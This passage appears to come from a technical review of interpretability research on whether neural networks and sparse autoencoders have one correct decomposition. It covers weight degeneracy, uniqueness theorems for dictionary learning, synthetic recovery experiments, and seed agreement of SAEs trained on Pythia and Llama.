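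Dependence can also come from how later layers use a layer's values. If they use only the sum of two quantities, adding an amount to one and subtracting it from the other doesn't change the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues look for such cases in the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to a layer's values. This test is less conclusive, because a change that has no effect to a first approximation may have one when it is larger.

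The last source is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that are on for the same inputs. When they are on, they pass their values along unchanged, so as a group they act like a linear map. We can then insert a matrix before them and undo it afterwards, as in the attention head, provided the matrix has no negative entries. A group of three synchronised neurons can have nine free directions, three of which come from the rescaling that every ReLU neuron allows. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

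Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in real networks. The conditions also refer only to the training data, so two weight settings equivalent by this standard may behave differently on other inputs.

### Counting the parameters that matter

Since the dependences are approximate, counting free directions requires a tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues adapt a measure from singular learning theory, a statistical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same function. They define a behavioural loss, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of weight settings whose behavioural loss is below $\epsilon$, the effective parameter count is

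$$N_{\text{eff}}(\epsilon) = 2\,\epsilon\,\frac{d}{d\epsilon}\log V(\epsilon)$$

This count measures how fast the volume $V$ shrinks as the tolerance $\epsilon$ gets stricter. If $n$ weights each add a squared term to the loss, $V$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{n/2}$ and the count is $n$. Weights with no effect on the output add nothing to the count. The count needn't be a whole number. A single weight $w$ with loss $w^4$ counts as half a parameter, because the range of acceptable values shrinks more slowly than it would for $w^2$.

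The answer can depend on $\epsilon$, the tolerance for treating solutions as near-equal. For the loss $0.01w^2 + w^4$, the two terms are equal when $w = 0.1$, where the total is 0.0002. The count is close to 0.5 at tolerances far above that total and close to 1 at tolerances far below it. Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of $\epsilon$ an open problem. For networks trained on one task with different seeds, they suggest a value on the order of the variation between seeds.

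Singular learning theory also predicts that learning favours degenerate solutions, which take up more volume, and that these generalise better to new data. The VPD argument starts from a similar premise. However, the prediction applies directly only to an idealised Bayesian learner with unlimited data, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the theory must be extended before it can be applied to real networks.

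### Removing the degeneracy

The 2024 paper, which has the same first author as the VPD paper, treats degeneracy as an obstacle to remove. If many weights don't contribute to the computation, a description that omits them should have fewer interactions between its parts and be easier to understand.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove a version of this for fully connected ReLU networks. For every effective parameter that the network loses to dependent activations or synchronised neurons, there is a representation with at least one more non-interacting pair of variables in adjacent layers. In the earlier example, the weights 3 and 1 can become 4 and 0, which disconnects the second neuron. With synchronised neurons, a change of coordinates can turn a block of weights into an identity matrix, whose off-diagonal entries are all zero.

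The proof doesn't cover the downstream kind of dependence, and its procedure is awkward to use when dependences are only approximate. For practical use, the paper proposes the interaction basis, a new set of axes for each layer's activations. The method first drops directions in which the activations don't vary and rescales the rest so that the activations vary equally in every direction. It then rotates the axes to line up with the directions that most affect the network's output, and drops those with no effect.

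If one multiplies a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and adjusts the next weights so that the network still computes the same function, the interaction basis stays the same, except that some axes may point the opposite way. The basis is not unique, however, when two axes affect the outputs equally. If a layer's rescaled activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$ and the outputs are $3a_1$ and $a_2$, the basis has to use the original axes. If the outputs are $a_1$ and $a_2$, any rotated pair of axes works equally well, as with the identity matrix in the SPD example.

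The recipe therefore usually gives one answer for a network with very degenerate weights. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an answer is useful, using a variant of the recipe that looks at effects on the next layer instead of the final output. It compared this variant with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most.

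The new basis had mixed to good results on small networks. In five transformers trained to add numbers with wraparound, PCA returned about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer, while the new basis returned 3. The new basis also gave sparser interactions across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the next layer in only three. In small image classifiers, it gave sparser interactions every time. It also isolated a direction in those classifiers that separates animals from vehicles. Using the true label to correct the activation along that direction raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

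The features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA on the language models GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it allows no more features than the layer has dimensions, which rules out superposition. The basis was close to unique on these models, but it was probably the wrong kind of description for them.

### Networks trained separately on one task

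The premise also covers networks that reach the same performance in different ways. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute that measured this in 3,400 recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward:

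$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

The tasks were to store several bits, to compare two values separated by a delay, to generate sine waves and to track a position from information about movement. All networks trained on a task had to reach the same low error. The researchers then measured how much 50 networks differed in behaviour, dynamics and weights. They tested behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training. For dynamics, they compared the structure of the paths that the hidden states follow. For weights, they measured the distance between the recurrent matrices $W_h$ after allowing for the arbitrary numbering of neurons.

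| What increases | Differences in behaviour | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fall | Fall | Rise |
| Feature learning | Rise | Fall | Rise |
| Network width | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalties | Fall | Fall | Fall |

Feature learning here means how much a network changes its internal representations during training, rather than keeping the random ones it starts with. The researchers held feature learning constant as they widened the networks, to separate its effect from that of width.

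Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics but less similar weights. Huang and Rajan suggest that the weights differ more because the solutions to a harder task lie further apart in a space with more relevant dimensions, and because networks have to move further from their starting weights to reach them. In either case, a large distance between weights is poor evidence that two networks work differently.

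Some of that distance may also be trivial. Because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A distance that allows only for renumbering neurons still treats the two versions as different.

But a task can have other solutions even when trained networks all have similar dynamics. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) presents a method that trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that can be linearly predicted from the activity of earlier ones. The later networks still solved the tasks, but they kept information in changing patterns of activity, whereas ordinary networks settle into stable states. Some did better on difficult inputs unlike the training data. Ordinary training had therefore found only some of the solutions.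 A decomposition method whose runs agree could likewise be finding only some of the possible decompositions.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

The best-known case of different mechanisms for one task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around at 59. They reported two algorithms, both of which begin by placing the numbers on a circle.

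The Clock algorithm adds numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, is the same angle as 30°, which is the position of 1. The network represents each angle by the coordinates of a point on the dial, so adding two angles requires multiplying the coordinates of their points, which attention can do.

The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3, this point lies at 15°, at a distance of 0.26 from the centre. For 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, it lies at 195°, at a distance of 0.97. These directions are opposite, so both points are on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30°. The network can double the angle using only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$.

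The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 3 and the midpoint of 10 and 4 are both the centre, although the sums differ. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. In one network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

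The algorithms leave different traces in the outputs. For a circle with frequency $k$ and $w = 2\pi k/59$, the scores for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues isolated each of three circles in a network with constant attention. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. As they increased how much of the normal attention mechanism networks kept, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Some networks appeared to combine the two, and many used neither. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles at all.

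Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group as a whole. In a Clock network from Zhong and colleagues' own code release, the inputs formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, rather than the ring that angle addition should produce. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two architectures had nearly the same distribution of neuron responses. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

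McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fit all the known circuits into one scheme. A network uses a few frequencies. For each frequency, neurons respond to a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle, and the correct answer is the number these sets have in common. McCracken and colleagues compare this scheme to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures.

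There may be one solution at this level of description, but there are still many at a more detailed level. For 59 numbers there are 29 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses three of them could use any of 3,654 sets. The number of solutions to the task therefore depends on which differences we count.

### Theorems that fix the weights

Some mathematical results limit the premise. In 1992 the mathematician Héctor Sussmann proved a uniqueness theorem for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, which Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, states and extends. With one input and one output, such a network computes

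$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\tanh(b_i x + c_i)$$

Suppose the network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Then any other network with $h$ hidden units that computes this function differs only in the order of its units and the signs of their weights. With ten units there are $2^{10} \times 10!$ equivalent weight settings, or about 3.7 billion, but all of them contain the same ten units. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to networks with several layers of tanh units, under conditions that exclude coincidences between weights.

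If a network isn't minimal, many more weight settings compute the same function. If two units are identical, any division of output weight between them gives the same function. But Farrugia-Roberts gives a procedure that merges duplicate units, removes useless ones, and then standardizes the signs and order of the rest. This reduces every network with the same function to the same minimal network.

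The theorems require the two functions to be equal at every input, while the premise about degeneracy needs only near-equality. Consider two units that compute $\tanh(x)$ and $\tanh(1.001x)$. Because the units differ, the theorem can apply to a network that contains both. Yet shifting an output weight of 1 from one to the other changes the output by less than 0.0005 for any $x$. A network with many such near-duplicates has essentially unique weights according to the theorem, but it also has a large space of practically equivalent weight settings. The premise therefore still holds, at least as a claim about nearly equivalent weight settings.

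### From many networks to many decompositions

When researchers compare decompositions across seeds, they hold the network's weights fixed, so the existence of other weight settings that compute the same function can't by itself make the decompositions differ. As with the rotated toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, each equivalent weight setting of the attention head has its own version of the same decomposition.

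Differences between trained networks also don't show whether a single network has one correct decomposition or many. Two modular-addition networks may use different frequencies, but Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network relies on frequencies 17, 3 and 44, and every sound analysis of it should find those three. Other choices in describing the same network are arbitrary. Its embeddings spread the numbers evenly around a circle for each frequency, so they give no reason to prefer one pair of perpendicular directions over another when describing the circle's plane.

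The conclusion therefore also needs the premise that a single fixed network has many sets of parts that score about equally well and are about equally faithful.

Many sets will plausibly score about equally well. SAEs are themselves neural networks, and if separately trained networks often solve a task in different ways, separately trained SAEs may do so too. But this is an analogy, and the amount of degeneracy in the recurrent networks varied with the task and the training. Sparsity penalties made those networks more alike. Most decomposition methods also favour sparsity, which may make the sets they find more alike too.

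The analogy gives much less support to the claim that the sets are equally faithful. Two recurrent networks with the same low error have both solved their task, because the error measures how well they do it. But a decomposition's loss is only a proxy for faithfulness, so two decompositions with the same loss may not both describe the network correctly.

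## Synthetic data where the true dictionary is known

Researchers who generate data from known features can check whether an SAE recovers them. They can also choose data that provably has only one correct dictionary. If training runs disagree on such data, it can't be because several dictionaries are equally correct.

### When only one dictionary fits

SAEs are one way to attack an older problem, sparse dictionary learning. In this problem, each data point $x$ is a sum of a few vectors from an unknown dictionary:

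$$x = Af$$

The $d$ columns of $A$ are the dictionary vectors. The code $f$ lists their strengths, and at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. The task is to find both the dictionary and the codes from the data alone.

Without the limit on $k$, recovering $A$ from the data would be impossible, because for any invertible matrix $M$, the dictionary $AM$ with the codes $M^{-1}f$ gives exactly the same data. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $M^{-1}f$ usually has many non-zero entries even when $f$ has few.

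Sparsity alone doesn't always make a code unique. In the earlier example of four vectors in a plane, one point had two codes, each with two active entries. The spark condition rules this out by requiring that different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries always give different data points. If two such codes gave the same point, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and would produce zero. So the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ dictionary vectors is linearly independent. This requires at least $2k$ dimensions, and with that many, random directions satisfy it with probability 1.

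Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary is then unique if the data cover enough combinations of features. For any $d$ and $k$, there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

codes with the following property. If a dictionary that satisfies the spark condition turns these codes into data, then any other dictionary of $d$ vectors that reproduces the data exactly, with at most $k$ active at a time, is the same up to order and scale. Song and colleagues adapted this theorem to SAEs. Their version requires the spark condition of both dictionaries, while the original requires it only of the one that generated the data.

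The proof is easiest to follow for $k = 2$, where each pair of features produces data points in one plane. The data contain $2\binom{d}{2}$ points from each plane. A rival dictionary has only $\binom{d}{2}$ pairs to represent them, so at least two points from the same plane must share a rival pair. Two independent points fix a plane, so the rival pair spans the same plane as the original pair. The plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line through feature 1. With some further argument, Hillar and Sommer show that the rival pairs that span these two planes must share a vector, which must lie on that line.

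### How much data the theorems ask for

With 16 features and 3 active, there are 560 possible combinations, so the theorem's bound is 3 × 560² = 940,800 data points. Song and colleagues closely recovered such a dictionary from 50,000, so the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

The general bound is large partly because the same set of codes has to work for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition. For one given dictionary, Hillar and Sommer prove that $k + 1$ points with random strengths from each combination are enough. That makes 2,240 points here, and 50,000 random points contain about 89 from each combination. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, lowered the general bound to 17,936. They also showed that if the noise is small enough, the error in the dictionary grows at most in proportion to it.

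All three bounds grow extremely fast:

| Features | Active at once | Hillar and Sommer, any dictionary | Garfinkle and Hillar | Hillar and Sommer, one given dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 940,800 | 17,936 | 2,240 |
| 80 | 8 | 6.7 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2.6 × 10¹¹ |
| 16,384 | 20 | 1.2 × 10¹³³ | 2.5 × 10⁷¹ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁷ |
| 65,536 | 80 | 6.1 × 10⁵³⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁷³ | 2.2 × 10²⁶⁸ |

The last two rows give the sizes of SAEs that Song and colleagues trained on language models, using 500 million tokens each. No dataset could come near the bounds for these sizes, so these theorems can't guarantee a unique dictionary there, but they don't show that rival dictionaries exist either. In another experiment, with 80 features and 8 active, Song and colleagues again used 50,000 data points, a tiny fraction of the smallest bound, and came close to recovering the features.

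### Sixteen planted features

In their first experiment, Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and made each data point from three of them, with Gaussian strengths. They trained TopK SAEs and standard SAEs, each with 16 latents. The TopK SAEs kept three latents active, the true number, and the standard SAEs used ReLU and a penalty on the latents' strengths. They then matched the learned vectors one-to-one with the true ones, ignoring signs.

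The TopK SAE scored 0.97 and the standard SAE 0.63. Across five seeds, agreement between runs and recovery of the true dictionary rose together and levelled off at similar values. So when only one dictionary fits the data, one common method, the TopK SAE, comes close to finding it every time.

The standard SAE may have recovered almost nothing. Its score of 0.63 is close to the roughly 0.6 that two unrelated sets of 16 random directions would get in eight dimensions. The test may also have been unfair to the standard SAE. If the Gaussian strengths are centred on zero, half of them are negative, but a standard SAE's latents can't be negative. It would need two latents for each feature, one for each sign, and it had only one.

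A larger experiment by Korznikov and colleagues avoids this problem because all its strengths are positive. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four types of SAE the right number of latents and the right average sparsity. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three types recovered almost none, although their reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the data. For example, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8 in the dictionary of BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents rather than the number on each input.

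These failures matter for the argument that disagreement reflects many faithful solutions. The planted dictionary could account for all of the variation, so the three failing SAEs were both wrong and worse than the best solution. With real activations, nobody would know this, and a reconstruction that captured two thirds of the variation might look acceptable.

The reason TopK does so well is less clear. Song and colleagues argue that its training objective encourages the conditions of the uniqueness theorem. They prove that a dictionary satisfies the spark condition if the SAE's encoder can exactly recover every code with $k$ active entries from the decoder's output.

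But an ordinary SAE can't pass this test exactly if it has more latents than dimensions and $k$ is at least 2. Its encoder takes the dot product of each latent's encoder vector with the data point, adds a constant, and keeps the largest values. When latents $i$ and $j$ are both active, the strength of $j$ leaves the value for $i$ unchanged only if encoder vector $i$ is orthogonal to decoder vector $j$. If this held for every pair, the decoder vectors would all be linearly independent, which is impossible when they outnumber the dimensions. Nelson and colleagues raise a similar concern, suggesting that an SAE's nearly linear encoder is too weak to learn the solutions that identifiability theory covers.

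The theorem explains why these data have one correct dictionary, but not why TopK gets close to it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active features for every input leaves fewer alternatives for training to find.

### More latents than features

Song and colleagues then trained a TopK SAE with 160 latents on data with 80 true features, 8 of them active at a time. It recovered the true features with a score of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other only at 0.77. They attribute this to "selection ambiguity", meaning that with spare latents, several can match the same feature well, and different runs end up with different sets of good matches.

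Suppose the true dictionary has two features at right angles, "red" and "round", and each SAE has three latents. One run learns "red" twice and "round" once, while another learns "red" once and "round" twice. Each run contains both features, so each scores 1 against the true dictionary. But matching the runs one-to-one pairs the spare "red" latent with the spare "round" latent. Their cosine is 0, which lowers the agreement between runs to 0.67.

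Some of the gap between 0.95 and 0.77 arises because the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. But the duplicates are real. In a related run with 40 features and 160 latents, the latents' similarity to their nearest true feature stayed high well past the fortieth latent.

This is the clearest case in which runs disagree although each is nearly right. But it offers only limited support for the idea that a network has many decompositions, because both runs contain about the same 80 features, and merging the duplicates would give nearly the same list for each.

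Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee of uniqueness weakens quickly as a dictionary grows larger than the true one. When the dictionary is slightly too large, their theorem still guarantees that it contains some of the true vectors. Once it has twice as many vectors as the true dictionary and more than one is active at a time, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Fewer latents than features

With 80 latents for 800 equally common features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. The recovery score suggests that the low agreement did not come from each run correctly learning a different tenth of the features.

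When Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20-dimensional data, they got 0.742 and 0.621. 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 random features and about 0.52 against 80 other random directions, so the SAEs did only slightly better than chance on both measures.

Most of the latents are probably blends of several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (*SynthSAEBench*, 2026) explain that the reconstruction loss rewards blending when an SAE has too few latents, because a latent that points partly towards several features reduces the error on all of them. When two runs learn different blends, both lists of features are therefore inaccurate as well as incomplete.

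Song and colleagues also divided the 800 features into groups and made each data point from features of a single group. As the number of groups increased from one to 100, agreement between runs rose from 0.621 to 0.665, but recovery of the truth stayed at about 0.74. So agreement, which they recommend as a stand-in for recovery when the truth is unknown, didn't track recovery in this experiment.

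### Common and rare features

Word frequencies in language roughly follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common one. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten groups of 80 and choosing among the groups with frequencies that followed the same law. The SAE again had 80 latents.

The most common groups got more than their share of the latents. The number of latents matching a group's features was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4. By this formula, the most common group, which supplies 34% of the data points, gets about 38 of the 80 latents. The rarest group supplies 3.4% and gets one or two, so nearly all of its 80 features have no latent of their own.

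This follows from the loss, which is an average over data points. If two features are equally strong and one appears ten times as often, a latent for the common one removes about ten times as much error. An SAE with too few latents for every feature therefore reaches a lower loss by using them for common features.

Rare features are harder to recover even when there are enough latents for every feature. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their experiment with features that appeared in anywhere from about one data point in 16 to one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, down from 99.9%, and the other types recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

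Agreement between runs also depends on how often a feature occurs. In a model with 400,000 features in 50,000 groups, Song and colleagues found that the latents most active on the data were also the most similar across runs, and they saw the same pattern in SAEs trained on language models. Low agreement on a rare feature is therefore weak evidence that several descriptions of it are equally good, because the SAE may not have learned the feature.

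### One feature at a time

The classical theorems assume an ideal search over dictionaries and codes. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead studies the reconstruction loss of an SAE with a real encoder. To simplify the mathematics, it uses the same matrix for the encoder and decoder and leaves out the sparsity penalty.

They assume that each feature is independently zero with probability $S$. As $S$ approaches 1, almost every nonzero data point contains a single feature. They prove that the true dictionary is then the only best solution, up to order, if there are as many latents as features and no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity. Intuitively, this is because a data point with one active feature lies exactly along that feature's direction.

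The condition on cosines severely limits how many features a layer can have. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $2n$ directions can all have cosines of zero or less with each other. A layer with 768 numbers could therefore hold at most 1,536 such features, far fewer than the 16,384 latents of a typical SAE for a layer of that size.

Cui and colleagues show that when features are less sparse, an SAE can have the right dictionary and still give the wrong codes. In one example, two features point in opposite directions and are active at strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They mostly cancel, leaving 0.2 along the first direction, and the SAE returns 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. No encoder could recover the true strengths from the data point alone, because both codes produce the same point. Opposite vectors are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails.

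### Optimal dictionaries without a sparse source

All the results so far assume that the data are sparse sums of features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, June 2026) instead examines what any dictionary must look like at a local optimum of the usual loss with a strength penalty, whatever the data.

The main condition for two latents with strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$ uses the rescaled strength $z_2/\bar{z}_2 - 1$, where $\bar{z}_2$ is the average of $z_2$. This equals −1 whenever latent 2 is off. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder vectors, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that the rescaled strength takes on inputs where latent 1 is off.

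Independent sparse features usually pass this test, because each varies widely while the other is off. But a feature such as "labrador" is active only when "dog" is active, so its rescaled value is always −1 when "dog" is off. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, so the two vectors must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" with this activation pattern.

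The penalty on strength explains why. Suppose a labrador activates two perpendicular latents at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the same input at a strength of about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with one latent for labradors and another for all other dogs, even if the network represents "dog" and "labrador" as separate directions. Runs could all agree on this division and still be wrong about the network. The classical theorems avoid the problem by requiring data with many combinations of features, but here "labrador" never appears without "dog".

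The best dictionary also depends on how many latents are available. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, there is an optimal solution in which each data point activates only one latent, which points straight at it. Data points that lie in the same direction from the SAE's bias can share a latent. Such a dictionary is little more than a list of the data points, so reaching the optimum doesn't guarantee useful features.

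Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents, but violations appeared when the same SAE processed code or French or German Wikipedia. In French text, for example, a latent for French loanwords was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was, which made the two hierarchical. The dictionary was suited to the text used in training, not to everything the network can represent. The theory doesn't determine how many dictionaries would suit that text, because its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and several dictionaries might meet them.

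### Which assumptions hold in language models

The uniqueness theorems assume a linear, sparse source. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that some concepts may not correspond to single linear directions. Some of what a model represents may also not be sparse. Dorrell discusses an earlier finding that SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 learn latents that are active on 10% to 50% of inputs and come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors. Dorrell's theory predicts such a pair when a single variable differs from its lowest value on more than half of the inputs. Even one opposite pair violates the spark condition. Nelson and colleagues say it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn allow unique codes.

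The theorems also take $k$ as given. Song and colleagues tested what happens when $k$ is wrong, using 40 features in 8 dimensions with 8 active at a time. Recovery was best when the SAE also used 8. It fell sharply when the SAE used fewer and more gradually when it used more. Nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model, and it may vary from token to token, but a TopK SAE uses the same $k$ for every token.

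Chanin and Garriga-Alonso hold that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, so their benchmark has 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions and SAEs with 4,096 latents. The features form hierarchies, tend to occur together and have Zipfian frequencies. None of the five types of SAE they tested recovered the features perfectly, though every feature was a linear direction. The best SAEs detected the planted features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the data contained the information needed to detect those features more accurately.

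The remaining assumption is that training finds the best solution. Three SAE types failed in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, which makes this doubtful even on simple data. But better optimisation may not help when the dictionary is too small. The matching pursuit SAE, one of the types in the benchmark, selects latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. It reconstructed the data better than any other type, but its latents matched the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved further and its latents matched the features even less well.

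## Sparse autoencoders retrained on Pythia and Llama

A language model has no planted features, so researchers who retrain an SAE on one can measure only whether the runs agree. Paulo and Belrose made this comparison mainly on Pythia 160M, a small language model from their research group, EleutherAI. They posted their results in January 2025 and published the final version at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

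### Two runs with different starting weights

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the model's sixth feedforward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Each run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. The shared data order probably made the runs easier to match. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), who used the same design in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, think it has this effect.

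A latent's encoder and decoder vectors start out pointing in the same direction but can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both cosines were at least 0.7. In an earlier blog post, EleutherAI explained that this threshold excludes over 99% of the latents whose partners differ between the two matchings.

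By this rule, the two runs shared 42% of their latents. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs, which suggests that most of the latents that failed to match were far from matching. The exact percentage is less certain, because the blog post reported 53% for the same layer, dictionary size and amount of data. Details of training can probably shift the figure by about ten points.

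For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. Disagreement remains at that size even under a looser rule that ignores cosine similarity. In the blog post's Pythia SAEs with 131,000 latents, more than 30% of latents had different partners in the two matchings.

### Nine runs

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on the same Pythia layer. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

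That is far more than one would expect if all latents were equally likely to reappear. If each had a 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would have no counterpart in any of the eight. So some latents must reappear in most runs while others hardly ever do.

The share of latents found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. They conclude that with a small number of runs, some latents will have no counterpart in any other run. But they used only nine runs, and in so few, a latent that reappears once in 50 runs would usually look the same as one that never reappears, so their result can't show what would happen with hundreds.

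### What raises and lowers agreement

Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose gave the SAEs more latents or let more latents be active at once, and it rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across Pythia's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

Lim and colleagues saw the same effect of $k$, the number of active latents, in SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if its decoder vector had a match of at least 0.7 in each of two other runs. The share of stable latents was 64% with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$, and only 3.4% with $k = 256$. Most latents in the SAEs with $k = 256$ never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

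Longer training may not make runs agree completely. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8%.

The results are also evidence against feature absorption as the main explanation for the disagreement. In feature absorption, a general latent doesn't fire on inputs that a more specific one covers. For example, a latent for words starting with L might not fire on "lion" if "lion" has its own latent. The EleutherAI blog post suggested that different runs might absorb different features. But absorption increases with longer training, while disagreement decreased, so Paulo and Belrose later concluded that absorption was probably not the main cause.

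### Unmatched latents with good explanations

Paulo and Belrose also asked whether the unmatched latents mean anything. A language model wrote a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of its activity, then used the explanation to guess which of 200 text passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

Latents that appeared in more runs had better explanations on average, but some unmatched latents also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its contrast, but they infer more generally that a single run probably misses some interpretable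 features.

However, a good explanation of a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, warn that high average scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features relevant to the model's computation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high explanation scores, although most latents were unstable between runs.

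### Whether the results rule out a single list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete, universal list of the features the model truly uses. They see the search for features as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can divide further.

The results show that one run doesn't produce a complete and correct list of features. If a latent that appears in only one run stands for a real feature, the other run missed that feature. If it doesn't, the list from the run that produced it contains an error. If the two runs describe the same activity in different but equally good ways, neither list is universal.

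Such a list could still exist if it is very long and each run finds a different part of it. With 35% of the latents in each run lacking a counterpart, the nine runs contain about 103,000 such latents. If all of these were real features, a dictionary of 32,768 latents could not hold them.

Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs from different runs seem to agree less as they get larger, but this is also compatible with a single long list of features. In the synthetic data, small dictionaries mostly learned common features, so a larger one would add rarer features, which differ more between runs. Larger dictionaries may also need more training before they agree.

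Rarity can't fully explain why some latents have no counterpart in other runs. In the nine Pythia runs, the rarest latents usually had no counterpart and the most frequent ones had counterparts in every run, but many unmatched latents fired more often than shared ones. Some of these unmatched latents may be blends of several features, and others may be different axes for a space that the runs share, as Gerasimov and colleagues propose.

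### The case for making agreement a priority

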